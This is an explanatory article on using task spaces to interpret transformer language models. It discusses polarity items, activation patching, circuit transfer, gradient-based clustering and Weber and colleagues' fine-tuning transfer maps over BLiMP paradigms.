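# Interpreting transformers through task spaces: what representational analyses reveal about language model behaviour

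## What a task space is

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. After enough training, it can do many things that nobody programmed individually, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, translating, adding numbers, and naming the country that Paris belongs to. Interpretability research tries to explain how a model does these things by looking at what happens inside it. One of its tools is the task space, a map of the tasks that a single model can do. Two tasks lie close together if the model handles them in related ways, for instance if training it on one makes it better at the other.

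Such a map is useful because test scores don't show whether a model has learned a general rule or separate word associations. "John did not see anything" and "If John sees anything, he will be surprised" are both grammatical, but "John did see anything" is not. Linguists call *anything*, *ever*, *anymore* and similar words negative polarity items because they appear mostly under negation and in a limited set of other contexts. Weber, Bruni and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces*, use the two grammatical sentences to show that a model could have learned one association between *not* and *anything* and another between *if* and *anything*, or a single rule that covers both.

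A decent candidate for the rule is that negative polarity items, such as *anything*, are acceptable in downward monotone (or downward entailing) environments, where a statement about a general thing carries over to a particular kind of it. If John did not see a dog, then he did not see a poodle, and if seeing a dog will surprise him, then seeing a poodle will too. In a plain positive sentence the inference goes the other way, so if he saw a poodle, he saw a dog. Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, describe the rule as a good approximation and point out that people's judgements about these inferences predict which sentences they accept. However, questions also allow *anything*, and they are not downward entailing in any obvious way.

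The usual way to test a model on this is with minimal pairs, each made up of a good sentence and a bad one that differ only in the feature under test. The model passes if it gives the good sentence the higher probability. In *BLiMPPI*, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) built such pairs for polarity items in 33 languages, and all twelve multilingual models they tested score above 98% on the English pairs. A model that predicts each word from only the previous four scores 62.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Simple associations between nearby words therefore do not explain the high scores on their own. They may still contribute, since across all the languages the large models average 94.5% on the pairs that this simpler model gets right and 87.7% on the rest.

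But a model could pass the test using either the general rule or a longer-range association between *not* and *anything*. Güven and colleagues left out conditionals, which are awkward to turn into minimal pairs. Adding them would not show which the model had learned, because a model with two good associations, one for negation and one for conditionals, would do well on both sets.

Testing whether the two tasks are connected could settle the question, or at least help. One way is to train the model a little further on the negated sentences alone and then test it on the conditional ones. If one rule serves both, the model should improve on the conditional sentences too, whereas if it has learned two separate associations, its performance on them should stay roughly the same. The extra training may also make *anything* more likely everywhere. Minimal pairs are useful here too, because they would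 show the word becoming more likely in the unacceptable sentences as well.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most ways of comparing tasks depend on a few facts about how these work. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the standard design. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to them twice:

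x′ = x + (head₁ + head₂ + … + headₙ)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Each attention head in the first line assigns a weight to the current position and every earlier one, then writes a weighted mixture of information from those positions into the current position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block in the second line, often called the feed-forward block, processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

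Because everything enters by addition, the score that *anything* receives just before this conversion is, apart from some rescaling, a sum with one contribution from each head, one from each MLP block and one from the original token. That is very convenient for researchers. They can delete a single contribution, or replace it with the one that the same head makes on a different sentence, and see what happens to the prediction. (The parts are not independent, though. Later heads read what earlier ones wrote, so a deletion early on has effects further up.)

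In "John did not see", the vector at *see* must contain information that makes *anything* a likely next word. Only an attention head can move that information there from *not*. If the model has learned separate associations for *not* and *if*, one head might copy information from *not* and a different head from *if*, and later layers might process each separately to predict *anything*. If the model has learned one rule that covers both words, they would change the residual stream in the same way, and later layers would respond to that change regardless of which word caused it.

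A model's parameters are the numbers learned in training, and they are the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they change with every sentence. Fine-tuning continues training on a small dataset, which changes the parameters. In prompting with examples, the user puts a few solved problems before the new one. The model does better because the examples change its activations, while its parameters stay the same. Either method can make a model good at a task, and researchers have used both to compare tasks.

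### A table of tasks

A task is a kind of problem that a model can solve, and in practice researchers specify it with a dataset of inputs and correct outputs. A task space is a table showing how similar each pair of tasks is, as measured inside one model, or a geometry drawn from that table. A small one, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| | *anything* after *not* | *anything* after *if* | country of a capital city |
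|---|---|---|---|
| *anything* after *not* | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| *anything* after *if* | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| country of a capital city | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The most important figure is the 0.8. If the model had two separate associations, this figure would probably be near 0.1, while accuracy on all three tasks would be the same.

The capital cities serve as a baseline, because a similarity of 0.8 means very little without other similarities to compare it with. *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)*, an online post that collects possible measures, makes this point about nearly all of them. Capitals are a rather easy baseline, though, because the two *anything* tasks share a good deal of vocabulary, which could account for some of the 0.8. A grammatical task that uses the same words but has nothing to do with polarity would be a harder comparison.

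The table is symmetric if its entries are angles between vectors, since the angle is the same in either order. It may not be symmetric if the entries measure how training on one task affects another. Training on a common task might help a rare one a lot, while training on the rare task helps the common one only a little. An entry can even be negative, if training on one task damages the other. The name "task space" comes from treating the similarities in a symmetric table as closeness and placing the tasks as points in a space. Drawing a table of training effects this way loses some of the information, so it is often better to keep the table.

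People also want these maps for uses beyond grammar. The post on task structure gives the example of a developer who wants a model that can help design vaccines but can't design a bioweapon. If the two tasks are close enough inside the model, any method that removes the bioweapon ability will also damage the vaccine ability, and a good map would show this in advance. This is hard because the map would have to predict behaviour that nobody has measured yet.

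### Where the idea came from

Task spaces began as a practical aid in multi-task learning, the practice of training one model on several tasks at once. Tasks trained together can help or interfere with each other, so it is useful to know which ones to combine. Weber and colleagues (2024) name work by Thrun and O'Sullivan from 1996 as one of the earliest attempts to build a space of task similarities. Computer vision researchers later built larger ones. Taskonomy, by Zamir and colleagues, arranged vision tasks by how well the internal representation a network learned for one task worked for another. Task2Vec, published by Achille and colleagues in 2019, represented each image-classification task as a vector computed from the Fisher information matrix, which measures, roughly, how strongly a network's output responds to a small change in each parameter.

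Neuroscientists already used a similar table of brain responses in representational similarity analysis (RSA). An experimenter shows a subject a set of pictures, records the response to each, and tabulates how much each pair of responses differs. RSA is attractive because researchers can compare this table with one from another brain, or from an artificial network, without working out which neuron corresponds to which. Interpretability researchers adopted the method to compare activations.

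Weber, Bruni and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to language in *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem*. They observed that a language model is a multi-task learner without being set up as one, because to predict text well it has to learn word order, agreement, polarity and much else in parallel. They took nine contexts that allow negative polarity items (among them negation, conditionals, questions and superlatives), counted each as a task, and tracked how LSTMs, an older design that transformers have since displaced, learned them from Wikipedia.

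Some of the nine contexts are much rarer than others. Sentences in which *not* permits a polarity item occur 712 times per 100,000 in the training text, while simple questions that permit one occur only 10 times. The networks needed fewer examples to learn the rarer contexts, with a correlation of 0.89 between frequency and examples needed. This may reflect transfer, but a network that has been trained on a few dozen examples of a rare context has also been trained on a great deal of English, and that alone might make it learn faster.

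So Weber and colleagues ran a control. For each context, they made a version of the training text in which polarity items appeared only in that context, and replaced the other sentences containing them with neutral ones of the same length. In seven of the nine contexts, networks trained on all the contexts learned faster and ended up more accurate than those trained on just one. The rare contexts gained most. The accuracy of the single-context networks also levelled off lower even though training continued, which the researchers take as a sign that variety mattered as well as quantity. Nine contexts are a small sample for a correlation, and two of them did not show the benefit. Still, the control is well designed, and its results are fair evidence that these networks had connected the contexts. The same four researchers built a full space of grammatical tasks for transformers in 2024.

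### Four kinds of evidence

There are by now many ways to fill in the table. The post on task structure lists twelve, but most of what researchers do falls under four headings:

- Training transfer and gradients measure how much fine-tuning on one task changes performance on another, or whether the two tasks would push the parameters in the same direction.
- Activations show whether the model computes similar internal vectors while it works on the two tasks.
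- Interventions with task vectors test whether adding or removing a direction in activation space that stands for one task changes what the model does on another.
- Shared components are the attention heads and MLP blocks that both tasks depend on.

These need not all give the same table, and two studies from 2026 that return to the *anything* question in transformers show how much the tables can differ.

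In *Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any*, Tang (2026) took the average residual stream just before the object in negated sentences, questions and conditionals, and subtracted the average for sentences where *anything* cannot go. He then removed the resulting direction at every layer while the model read new runs of the sentences. In all eleven models that had passed a preliminary check, this reduced the boost that negation gives to *anything* and *anyone* by between 21% and 76%, more than removing random directions did. That result is not very surprising, because negated sentences were used to build the direction. In eight of the eleven models, the removal also weakened *anything* after *only*, *the first to* and *regret*, which is better evidence because these contexts were not used to build it. The direction therefore seems to reflect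 something common to several contexts, though this part of the study was exploratory and the test bears on the *if* sentence only indirectly.

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, looked for components shared across eight polarity contexts and mostly did not find them. They used activation patching, which meant running the model on both members of a minimal pair, copying one component's activation from the first run into the second, and measuring how far the probability of *any* or *ever* moved. They did this for every component in each context, and the pattern of effects differed between contexts. With *no*, as in "No student…", some of the important attention was in earlier layers than in the other contexts. For conditionals and superlatives, different heads and MLP blocks had the largest effects. The same method did find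 shared components in sentences with a displaced *who* or *what* ("The man knows who the teacher liked"), where the same few heads in the middle layers had large effects across seven constructions. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that polarity items have no single mechanism of that sort in these models.

The results may be compatible. Different heads could detect *not* and *if* but write the same signal into the residual stream, so the model would have neither a single rule nor two separate associations. A search for common components would then find little, even though a search for a common direction would find one. Kumon and Yanaka warn that studies of the residual stream alone cannot distinguish such a model from one in which the same heads handle both words. Nobody has shown that models work this way. Tang worked with Qwen, Llama, GLM and Yi models and Kumon and Yanaka with Pythia and Gemma,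 so the disagreement could also be a difference between models.

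## Deciding what counts as one task

The small table of tasks above had one row for *anything* after *not* and another for *anything* after *if*. An analyst has to choose how to divide sentences into tasks before measuring anything, and that choice limits what the measurements can show. If both kinds of sentence were in one dataset, the table would lose the 0.8 similarity between them, and nobody could use it to examine whether the model connects the two. Giving *not*, *never* and *nobody* separate rows would add similarities that the original table doesn't include. Researchers also chose the nine polarity contexts in Weber and colleagues' study and the eight in Kumon and Yanaka's, rather than deriving them from the models.

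The choice of what counts as one task affects every later step, because each step relies on the dataset that represents the task. Researchers fine-tune the model on that dataset, usually compute a task vector by averaging over it, and define a circuit as a set of components that reproduces the model's behaviour on it. If the dataset mixes two things that the model does in different ways, all of these results will reflect a blend of the two, often without any sign of the problem.

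### Three ways to specify a task

Most researchers start from a labelled dataset. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) uses four tasks that earlier studies had made standard. In indirect object identification, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with *Mary*. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box and ends with a question about one of them. The other two are addition ("10 + 50 =") and sequence completion, in which a list of names repeats and the model must supply the next one.

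The labels define the right answers, so researchers can check that a model is able to do the task, but they don't control anything else about the prompts. These datasets come from templates, with fixed lists of names or objects to fill the gaps, and two tasks can seem related because their prompts contain similar words. Indirect object identification and sequence completion both have first names in the prompt and a first name as the answer, so some of the similarity between them could be about names. Conversely, a model may process "10 + 50 =" and "What is the addition of 20 and 40? Answer:" differently because one is a formula and the other a question, even though both call for the same operation.

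The format of the answer also matters. Rai and colleagues use only numbers that fit into a single token, because a longer answer would add the separate problem of producing several tokens in sequence. GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 split most two- and three-digit numbers into pieces, so Llama 3.1 is the only one of their three models with results on addition. Those results cover only numbers that Llama 3.1's tokenizer keeps whole.

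Minimal pairs control for much more. For indirect object identification, Rai and colleagues match each prompt with one in which a random name replaces the second *John*, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Sam gave a drink to". The template, the length and nearly all the words stay the same, so their effects should mostly cancel when researchers compare the two runs. The remaining difference should come from the repeated name, which signals that John is the giver and Mary the recipient. Collections of grammatical minimal pairs such as BLiMP rely on the same cancellation.

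But some of what cancels may be part of the task. *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)* describes a model as a set of simple algorithms plus a classifier that decides which to run for each input. If such a classifier exists, it might well give the same output for both sentences about the store, and a comparison between them would miss it. The post makes this point about an influential study of how GPT-2 identifies indirect objects, which ablated components by substituting averages from the same kind of prompt. Missing the classifier is a problem for a map of tasks, since the way a model recognises a task may be much of what makes two tasks similar.

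Pairs also differ in how much changes between the two prompts. For entity binding, Rai and colleagues change only the label of the box in the question. For addition, they replace "10 + 50 =" with an unrelated sum such as "27 + 13 =", which changes both operands and the answer. Comparing the two tasks' circuits therefore means comparing circuits found under different controls.

The third option is to generate artificial data in which a hidden variable decides the task. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a dataset of this kind, which they call multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of bits in two parts. Exactly one of the control bits is 1, and it selects a subtask. The subtask is to look at a few particular positions among the task bits, add them up, and answer 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. Here is a small made-up version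 with three subtasks and the same task bits throughout:

| Control bits | Task bits | Positions to add | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 2 and 7 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 2 and 5 | 0 |

The task bits are random in every subtask and the answer is always 0 or 1, so vocabulary, template and answer format are no help in identifying the subtask, and only the control bit shows which one an input belongs to. The designer also knows the correct grouping, since two inputs belong to the same subtask if they have the same control bit. A researcher can therefore test any measure of similarity by checking whether it groups such inputs together.

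The control bit itself remains a confound. Inputs from the same subtask share it, so a measure could pass the test by responding to the input rather than the computation. The basic version also has no degrees of similarity, so it can only show whether a measure finds the right groups. The post on task structure suggests several ways to add them. One is to count how many positions two subtasks share, which would make the second and third rows of the table partly similar, since both use position 2. Another is to build every subtask as a chain of small functions, choosing between two at each step. Subtasks 011 and 010 would then agree on two steps out of three, and a good measure should place them closer together than 011 and 100.

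However, the designer knows only how the data is structured, and a network could get every answer right while organising the work differently. Michaud and colleagues' training runs are fairly reassuring on this. They used 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. The error on each subtask stayed level for a while and then dropped, roughly in order from the most common to the least, as one would expect if the networks learned the subtasks separately. Ordinary text is harder because it has no control bits to mark the tasks, and nobody knows how it truly divides into them.

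### When the model divides things differently

*A starting point for making sense of task structure* objects that a human-made dataset "might not form a natural cluster for the model". The dataset might leave out inputs that the model handles the same way as those it includes, or include several kinds of input that the model handles differently. The post suggests that such a mismatch is plausibly the default.

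Rai and colleagues tested this on circuits. They made several variants of each task that a person would call the same task, such as using three people instead of two, a passive sentence instead of an active one, or "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. For each variant, they identified a separate circuit by keeping the 5% of the model's connections (edges) that mattered most. They compared these circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. For each task, model and kind of change, the average index across variants was between 0.30 and 0.66.

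A low Jaccard index can still mean that two circuits share many edges. Two circuits of equal size have 46% of their edges in common at an index of 0.30 and 80% at 0.66, while two random sets of edges score 0.026. More importantly, two circuits found on separate halves of the *same* variant score only 0.58, so much of the range is about what one would get by repeating the search on fresh examples. The clearest exceptions are changing names to letters, with an index between 0.30 and 0.39 depending on the model, and two changes to addition, which are adding a third operand (0.36) and using words instead of symbols (0.35).

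The addition results also show why overlap alone is a poor way to judge whether two prompts are the same task, since two circuits can evidently differ in many edges and still work on each other's prompts. The circuit found for "10 + 50 =" works as well on the question in words as the circuit found for that wording. The circuit for the wording works nearly as well on "10 + 50 =" as the circuit found for those symbols.

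The more useful test is whether a circuit found on one variant works on another. Rai and colleagues measured this by faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit scores the right answer above a wrong one by as much as the whole model does, and 0 if the margin is no larger than the model's on the corrupted prompt. They counted a transfer as failed when the transferred circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than resampling noise could explain. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

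Llama's indirect-object circuits show one-way transfer most clearly. The circuit found on three-person prompts scores 0.98 on two-person prompts, better than the 0.90 of the circuit found on two-person prompts. But the two-person circuit scores only 0.57 on three-person prompts, where the three-person circuit scores 0.98. Perhaps the longer prompts require everything the shorter ones do and something more. An analyst with only the two-person dataset could explain part of the task well but would have no way to know that the explanation was incomplete.

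The seven complete failures are stranger. Three came from changing names to letters, which failed on every model. Another three are in entity binding, where a person would obviously see the prompts as the same task, because they contained the same kind of list and differed only in which of eight boxes the question was about. On Qwen, the circuit found on questions about the third box scores 0.39 on questions about the last box, compared with 0.93 for the circuit found on the last-box questions themselves.

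This only partly supports the objection. Complete separation is rare, and about three quarters of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, so the proportions are weak evidence about tasks in general. But fewer than a third of the pairs had circuits that each worked well enough on both variants, as they should if the variants were a single task.

The opposite mistake, making the dataset too broad, is hard to notice. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity binding in equal parts and searched for one circuit, as they would for a single task. In Llama, the circuit for addition alone scores −0.17 on entity binding, and the one for entity binding alone scores 0.12 on addition, so the model appears to do the two tasks quite differently. The circuit from the mixture scores 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as the specialised circuits. Of its edges, 98% appear in one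 or both of those circuits, so it looks roughly like the two combined. Someone who believed the mixture was one task could not tell from the mixture circuit's scores that they were wrong.

With the main search method, mixed circuits scored reasonably well on both tasks in all ten model and task-pair combinations. With a cruder method, they failed to do so in two of nine cases, and in one of those the mixed circuit was good at addition but almost useless at entity binding. Mixing can therefore produce a circuit that works for both tasks, though it doesn't always, so a high faithfulness score is no evidence that a dataset contains only one task.

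### Grouping examples by what the model does

If human categories are unreliable, one response is to start from individual examples and let similarities inside the model decide which belong together. Michaud and colleagues tried this in 2023. Their theory was that models learn skills in indivisible pieces, or *quanta*, each of which a model either has or lacks. To look for the pieces, they compared gradients. The gradient for an example gives the direction and size of the change in each parameter that would most raise the loss, the model's prediction error, on that example. If the model uses the same components to predict two tokens, the gradients should be large in the same places and point in similar directions. The procedure was as follows:

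1. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters outside its embeddings, predicted with at least about 90% probability. A model that gets a token wrong may have no mechanism for it to find. They left out tokens that it could have copied from earlier in the text.
2. For each token, they computed the gradient over all the attention and MLP parameters, and scaled it to length 1. They ignored the embeddings, which may carry more information about the words than about the computation.
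3. They compared every pair of gradients by angle, using s = 1 − arccos(gᵢ · gⱼ)/π. This gives 1 for the same direction, 0.5 for perpendicular gradients and 0 for opposite ones.
4. They gave the resulting 10,000 × 10,000 table to a spectral clustering algorithm, which sorted the tokens into 400 groups.

Many of the groups made sense, though not all. In most of them, the tokens to be predicted were the same word or symbol, usually for the same reason. A few were more abstract, such as one that contained the next number in various numbered sequences. Its answers were all different but followed the same rule, which is the best evidence that the method can find more than shared vocabulary.

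The theory also predicts that group sizes, ranked from largest to smallest, should fall off as a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. Michaud and colleagues measured −1.24 for the language model, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. When they ran the same procedure on multitask sparse parity, where they had set the true exponent to −1.4, they got about −1.1. That error of 0.3 is nearly twice the gap between theory and measurement in the language model, so the rough agreement there is only weak evidence for the theory.

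The sparse parity run did pass the basic test, since inputs from the same subtask had more similar gradients on average than inputs from different subtasks. But this time the gradients covered all the parameters, including the weights attached to the control bits. A control bit set to 0 contributes nothing to the gradient of its own weights, so only inputs from the same subtask can have overlapping gradients on those weights. Part of the similarity could therefore come from the shared control bit.

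Michaud and colleagues acknowledge the method's problems. It assumes that each token depends on one skill, which they call probably unrealistic, since predictions of most tokens improve gradually as models get larger. It also took too much compute to use on anything but a tiny model. Finally, they had to choose the number of groups. They used 400, but 100 or 1,000 would have produced different tasks, and there was no clear way to tell which number was right.

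*The Loss Kernel* (2025) took a related approach, comparing inputs by how closely the model's losses on them are correlated. It also began with a case with a known answer, a two-layer transformer trained on both addition and division in modular arithmetic. Across 10,000 inputs, the similarities reflected the split between the two tasks, though separating two tasks is an easier test than separating 500.

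Rai and colleagues applied the idea to larger language models, using circuits in place of gradients. For each example, they estimate how much the model's answer depends on each edge, which gives a list of 32,491 numbers for GPT-2 and about a million for Llama. They compress these lists to a few dimensions and group them with a standard clustering algorithm, using statistical criteria to guide the number of groups. They look for a circuit in each group only after the clustering is done.

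On a mixture of tasks in GPT-2, this produced seven groups, four containing only indirect-object prompts and three containing only sequence-completion prompts. Prompts with two people, three people and letters ended up in different groups. The seven circuits reached a faithfulness of 86%, against 64% for a single circuit of the same size. But sorting the examples at random into the same number of groups also did much better than a single circuit, and sometimes as well as the real grouping. This is partly because the scoring uses whichever circuit works best for each test example, so having several circuits helps regardless of how the examples were grouped. Stronger evidence for the real grouping is that each of its circuits worked on its own kind of example and scored near zero on the others, whereas the circuits from random groups worked moderately well on everything.

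Even so, one group of prompts consisted of sentences and another of lists of names, so a method that sorted them by appearance would have separated them equally well. Ruling that out would require prompts that look alike but need different computations, such as the three rows of the parity table, which look the same except for their control bits. The groups also have no labels, so someone has to read the examples and decide what the task is. Rai and colleagues leave open what to do with a group that nobody can describe.

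## Measuring task similarity by fine-tuning

Letting the model sort the examples leaves a person to work out what each group is. Weber and colleagues went the other way in 2024. They started from tasks that linguists had already defined, trained a model a little further on each one, and measured what this did to all the others. They call the method similarity probing, and it has three steps:

1. Test the model on every task.
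2. Make one copy of the model per task, and fine-tune each copy on its own task.
3. Test every copy on every task again.

The transfer from task A to task B is the change in performance on B after fine-tuning on A. Weber and colleagues consider the two tasks similar if performance on B improves, related but in conflict if it gets worse, and unrelated if it stays the same.

Weber and colleagues took their tasks from BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020. BLiMP has 67 paradigms, each with 1,000 sentence pairs that a program generated from templates. The paradigms belong to 12 broader phenomena, such as determiner-noun agreement (*this dog*, *these dogs*). Weber and colleagues write that there are 13 phenomena, but they list 12. They treated every paradigm as a task, so a full table has 67 × 67 = 4,489 entries. For each task, they used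 850 pairs for fine-tuning and 150 for testing.

They trained three transformers, with 27, 70 and 203 million parameters, from scratch on Wikipedia and built the table at nine points during training. These models are very small. In most later work on the same questions, even the smallest model is several times larger than the biggest of these three.

### Isolating one task

Fine-tuning on ordinary sentences would spoil the measurement. Training on "John did not see anything" teaches the model a little about polarity items under negation, but also about English word order, the use of *did* with a bare verb, and sentences about someone called John. Some tasks, such as subject-verb agreement, come up in nearly every sentence, so any fine-tuning would train them.

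Weber and colleagues' solution is to fine-tune on the difference between the two sentences of a minimal pair, which they call fine-tuning via gradient differentials. They compute the gradient for the grammatical sentences, g⁺, and the gradient for the ungrammatical ones, g⁻, and subtract:

g^Δ = g⁺ − g⁻

The assumption is that a gradient is roughly a sum of parts, one for each thing the model could learn from the sentence. The parts that the two sentences share should then cancel when one gradient is subtracted from the other. In "John did not see anything" and "John did see anything", the contribution of *John did* cancels exactly, because the model reads left to right and makes the same predictions until the sentences diverge. After that the cancellation is only approximate, because the model predicts *see* and *anything* from different contexts.

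They then update only the parameters for which g⁺ and g⁻ differ by more than 0.001. On average, these are 5% of the parameters but account for 81% of the gradient mass (the total size of all the gradient's entries).

It helps to see what this procedure optimises. The gradient points towards higher loss and training goes the opposite way, so a step against g^Δ makes the good sentence more probable and the bad one less probable. In other words, it increases the margin

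m = log p(good) − log p(bad)

and a model passes a BLiMP pair when m is above zero. The fine-tuning therefore trains almost exactly the quantity that the test scores.

Weber and colleagues compared the new method with ordinary fine-tuning on the good sentences. The new method raised BLiMP accuracy at least as much on every phenomenon, which isn't very surprising, since ordinary fine-tuning never used the bad sentences. Their other check is more convincing. Ordinary fine-tuning badly damaged the model's ability to predict Wikipedia text, while the new method barely affected it, although nothing in the procedure guarantees this.

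The isolation is still imperfect. The probability of a whole sentence includes the probability of *not*, so a model could widen the margin between the two sentences about John by making *not* more likely after *did*, without learning how the word *anything* is used.

### Comparing the gradients directly

The differentials also give a way to compare tasks without retesting the model. Weber and colleagues use two measures. Subspace overlap is the Jaccard index again, this time over the parameters that each task keeps. Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two differentials, computed over the parameters that both tasks keep. (Michaud and colleagues compared gradients by angle too, but for single tokens and without subtracting anything.)

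Suppose a model had only four parameters, with these differentials:

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 | Parameter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Task B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Task A keeps parameters 1 and 4, and task B keeps 1, 3 and 4. They share two out of three, so the overlap is 2/3. On the two shared parameters, A's differential is (0.4, 0.3) and B's is (0.3, −0.1). The cosine is

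(0.4 × 0.3 + 0.3 × −0.1) / (0.5 × 0.316) = 0.09 / 0.158 = 0.57

The two tasks' entries have the same sign for parameter 1 and opposite signs for parameter 4. The entries for parameter 1 are larger, so the cosine is positive, and Weber and colleagues would expect training on either task to help the other. They would expect interference if the overlap were large and the cosine negative, and no effect if there were hardly any overlap.

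In the largest model, alignment correlates with measured transfer at 0.69, and overlap at only 0.39. Two tasks can evidently use the same parameters but need opposite changes to them. Weber and colleagues expected the product of the two measures to predict transfer best, but it correlates at only 0.46. One possible reason is that overlap counts every parameter equally, including those that barely passed the threshold.

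The 0.69 is less impressive than it looks as a confirmation of the map, because alignment and transfer are close to being the same measurement. If the model takes a small step of size η against A's differential, the margin on task B changes by approximately

η × (g^Δ of A · g^Δ of B)

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. That sum is 0.09 in the example, the same 0.09 that appears at the top of the cosine. So a positive cosine nearly guarantees that the first small step on A helps B. The correlation falls short of 1 partly because the fine-tuning took up to 20 steps, and partly because accuracy only changes when a margin crosses zero. It shows that the small-step approximation holds up reasonably well, which is useful to know, since it means that researchers can estimate transfer from gradients. But anything that misleads one measure will probably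 mislead the other too.

### How the scores treat gains and losses

To report transfer, Weber and colleagues divide each gain in accuracy by the largest possible gain and each loss by the largest possible loss, instead of using percentage points. From a starting accuracy of 80%, the largest possible gain is 20 points and the largest possible loss is 80. A gain of five points scores 5/20 = +0.25, while a loss of five points scores −5/80 = −0.06.

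The transfer score expresses a gain as the share of remaining errors that fine-tuning removed, and a loss as the share of correct answers that it lost. Each measure is sensible on its own, but averaging them is a problem because gains and losses count equally only when the starting accuracy is 50%. If fine-tuning raises one task from 80% to 85% and lowers another from 80% to 75%, the average accuracy stays the same, but the average transfer is about +0.09.

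This also complicates comparisons between models. A five-point gain from 60% accuracy scores 0.125, half as much as the same gain from 80%. If a larger model starts with higher accuracy, its transfers will look larger for the same change in points. Weber and colleagues find that bigger models generalise more within a phenomenon, and the scoring could explain some of that. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because alignment between related paradigms also rises faster and further in the larger models, and gradient alignment doesn't involve this normalisation.

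### What the maps show

To check whether the table follows linguistic categories, Weber and colleagues built an artificial one with a 1 for each pair of paradigms from the same phenomenon and a 0 for every other pair, and correlated it with the measured tables. They did the same with two controls for vocabulary, one counting shared words and the other comparing how often each word occurs. For the largest model, the correlations were:

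| Compared with | Transfer | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Same phenomenon | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Shared words | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Word frequencies | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The phenomena correlate with the map more strongly than either control does, so the map reflects more than overall vocabulary. But they explain only 11% of the variation in transfer and 19% of the variation in alignment (the squared correlations). Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a table of ones and zeros cannot match similarities that vary by degree, and only 189 of the 2,211 pairs of paradigms belong to the same phenomenon. Much of the remaining variation could still reflect structure that the linguists' categories miss. The same comparison could also test a disputed theory of grammar if somebody turned its predictions into a table, but Weber and colleagues leave this for later.

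The vocabulary controls compare all the words in two paradigms, but transfer may depend on only a few of them. Nearly every determiner-noun pair depends on *this*, *these*, *that* or *those*, and four words hardly affect a measure of overall vocabulary. Neither control covers sentence templates, which paradigms from the same phenomenon often share.

The averages within each phenomenon are more informative than the overall correlation. The last column gives the standard deviation, which shows how much the pairs of paradigms differ from each other:

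| Phenomenon | Paradigms | 27M model | 70M model | 203M model | Spread (203M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement | 8 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Quantifiers | 4 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 6 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Polarity items | 7 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 7 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Binding | 7 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
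| Irregular forms | 2 | −0.42 | −0.62 | −0.97 | 0.05 |

Determiner-noun agreement is the clearest success. Fine-tuning on any of its eight paradigms tends to help the others, and more so in larger models. It is also the easiest case, since the paradigms are close variants of a single test. They differ in whether the noun or the determiner changes, whether the noun has an irregular plural, and whether an adjective separates the two.

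Binding concerns which noun a word like *himself* can refer to. The average transfer between binding paradigms is close to zero and most individual transfers are small, so fine-tuning on one paradigm has little effect on the others. Weber and colleagues conclude that the model has a separate solution for each paradigm.

In a filler-gap dependency, a word such as *who* appears early in the sentence and leaves a gap later on, as in "I know who the man liked", where nothing follows *liked*. These paradigms have almost the same average as binding, but their average comes from opposite extremes cancelling out. Their standard deviation is 1.0, which on a scale from −1 to +1 is possible only if nearly every value is at one end or the other. Fine-tuning on one filler-gap paradigm must therefore fix some of the others almost completely and ruin the rest. Weber and colleagues infer that the model has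 found groups of related paradigms but cannot reconcile them.

A simpler explanation would also fit these numbers. In two of BLiMP's seven filler-gap paradigms, the good sentence has a question word where the bad one has *that*, as in "I know who the man liked" and "I know that the man liked". In the other five, *that* is right and the question word is wrong, as in "I know that the man liked him" and "I know who the man liked him". Suppose fine-tuning only teaches the model to prefer *that*, or to prefer question words, regardless of what follows. Fine-tuning on one paradigm would then fix the paradigms that need the same word and ruin those that need the other. Of the 21 pairs, 11 would score +1 and 10 would score −1. The average would be 0.05 and the spread 1.0, which match the figures for the largest model.

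This doesn't prove that the updates worked that way, but it would be a strange coincidence otherwise. The results for irregular forms fit the same account. One paradigm requires "the broken vase" over "the broke vase", and the other requires "he broke the vase" over "he broken the vase". A model that came to prefer *broken* in both would get the first right and the second wrong, and the transfer between them is −0.97.

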